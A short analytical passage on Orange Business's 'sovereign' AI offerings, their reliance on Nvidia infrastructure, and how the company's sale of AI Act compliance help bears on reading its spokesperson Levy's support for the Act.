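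The "sovereign" AI that Orange Business sells mainly offers control over where data are stored and who runs the service. A press release on AETOSWire promotes Live Intelligence in the Gulf as "trusted, sovereign" AI, with a local cloud in Saudi Arabia and computing infrastructure from the American company Nvidia. Île-de-France isn't fully independent of American technology either, as it was testing Microsoft's Copilot with 15% of its staff when Orange Business described the region's sovereign set-up.

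The company also sells help with the AI Act and warns in a text on ethical AI that the Act "comes with teeth". Levy's employer therefore gains when customers worry about foreign clouds or EU fines. That is a reason to read his support for the Act with some care, though it isn't evidence that he is insincere. This applies especially to the company's own site, where advice to start compliance work at once is also a sales pitch.

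Orange's commercial interest doesn't predict what Levy would say about sovereignty either, because strict rules against American suppliers could help the company sell Cloud Avenue but could also hurt a product that runs on Nvidia's infrastructure.
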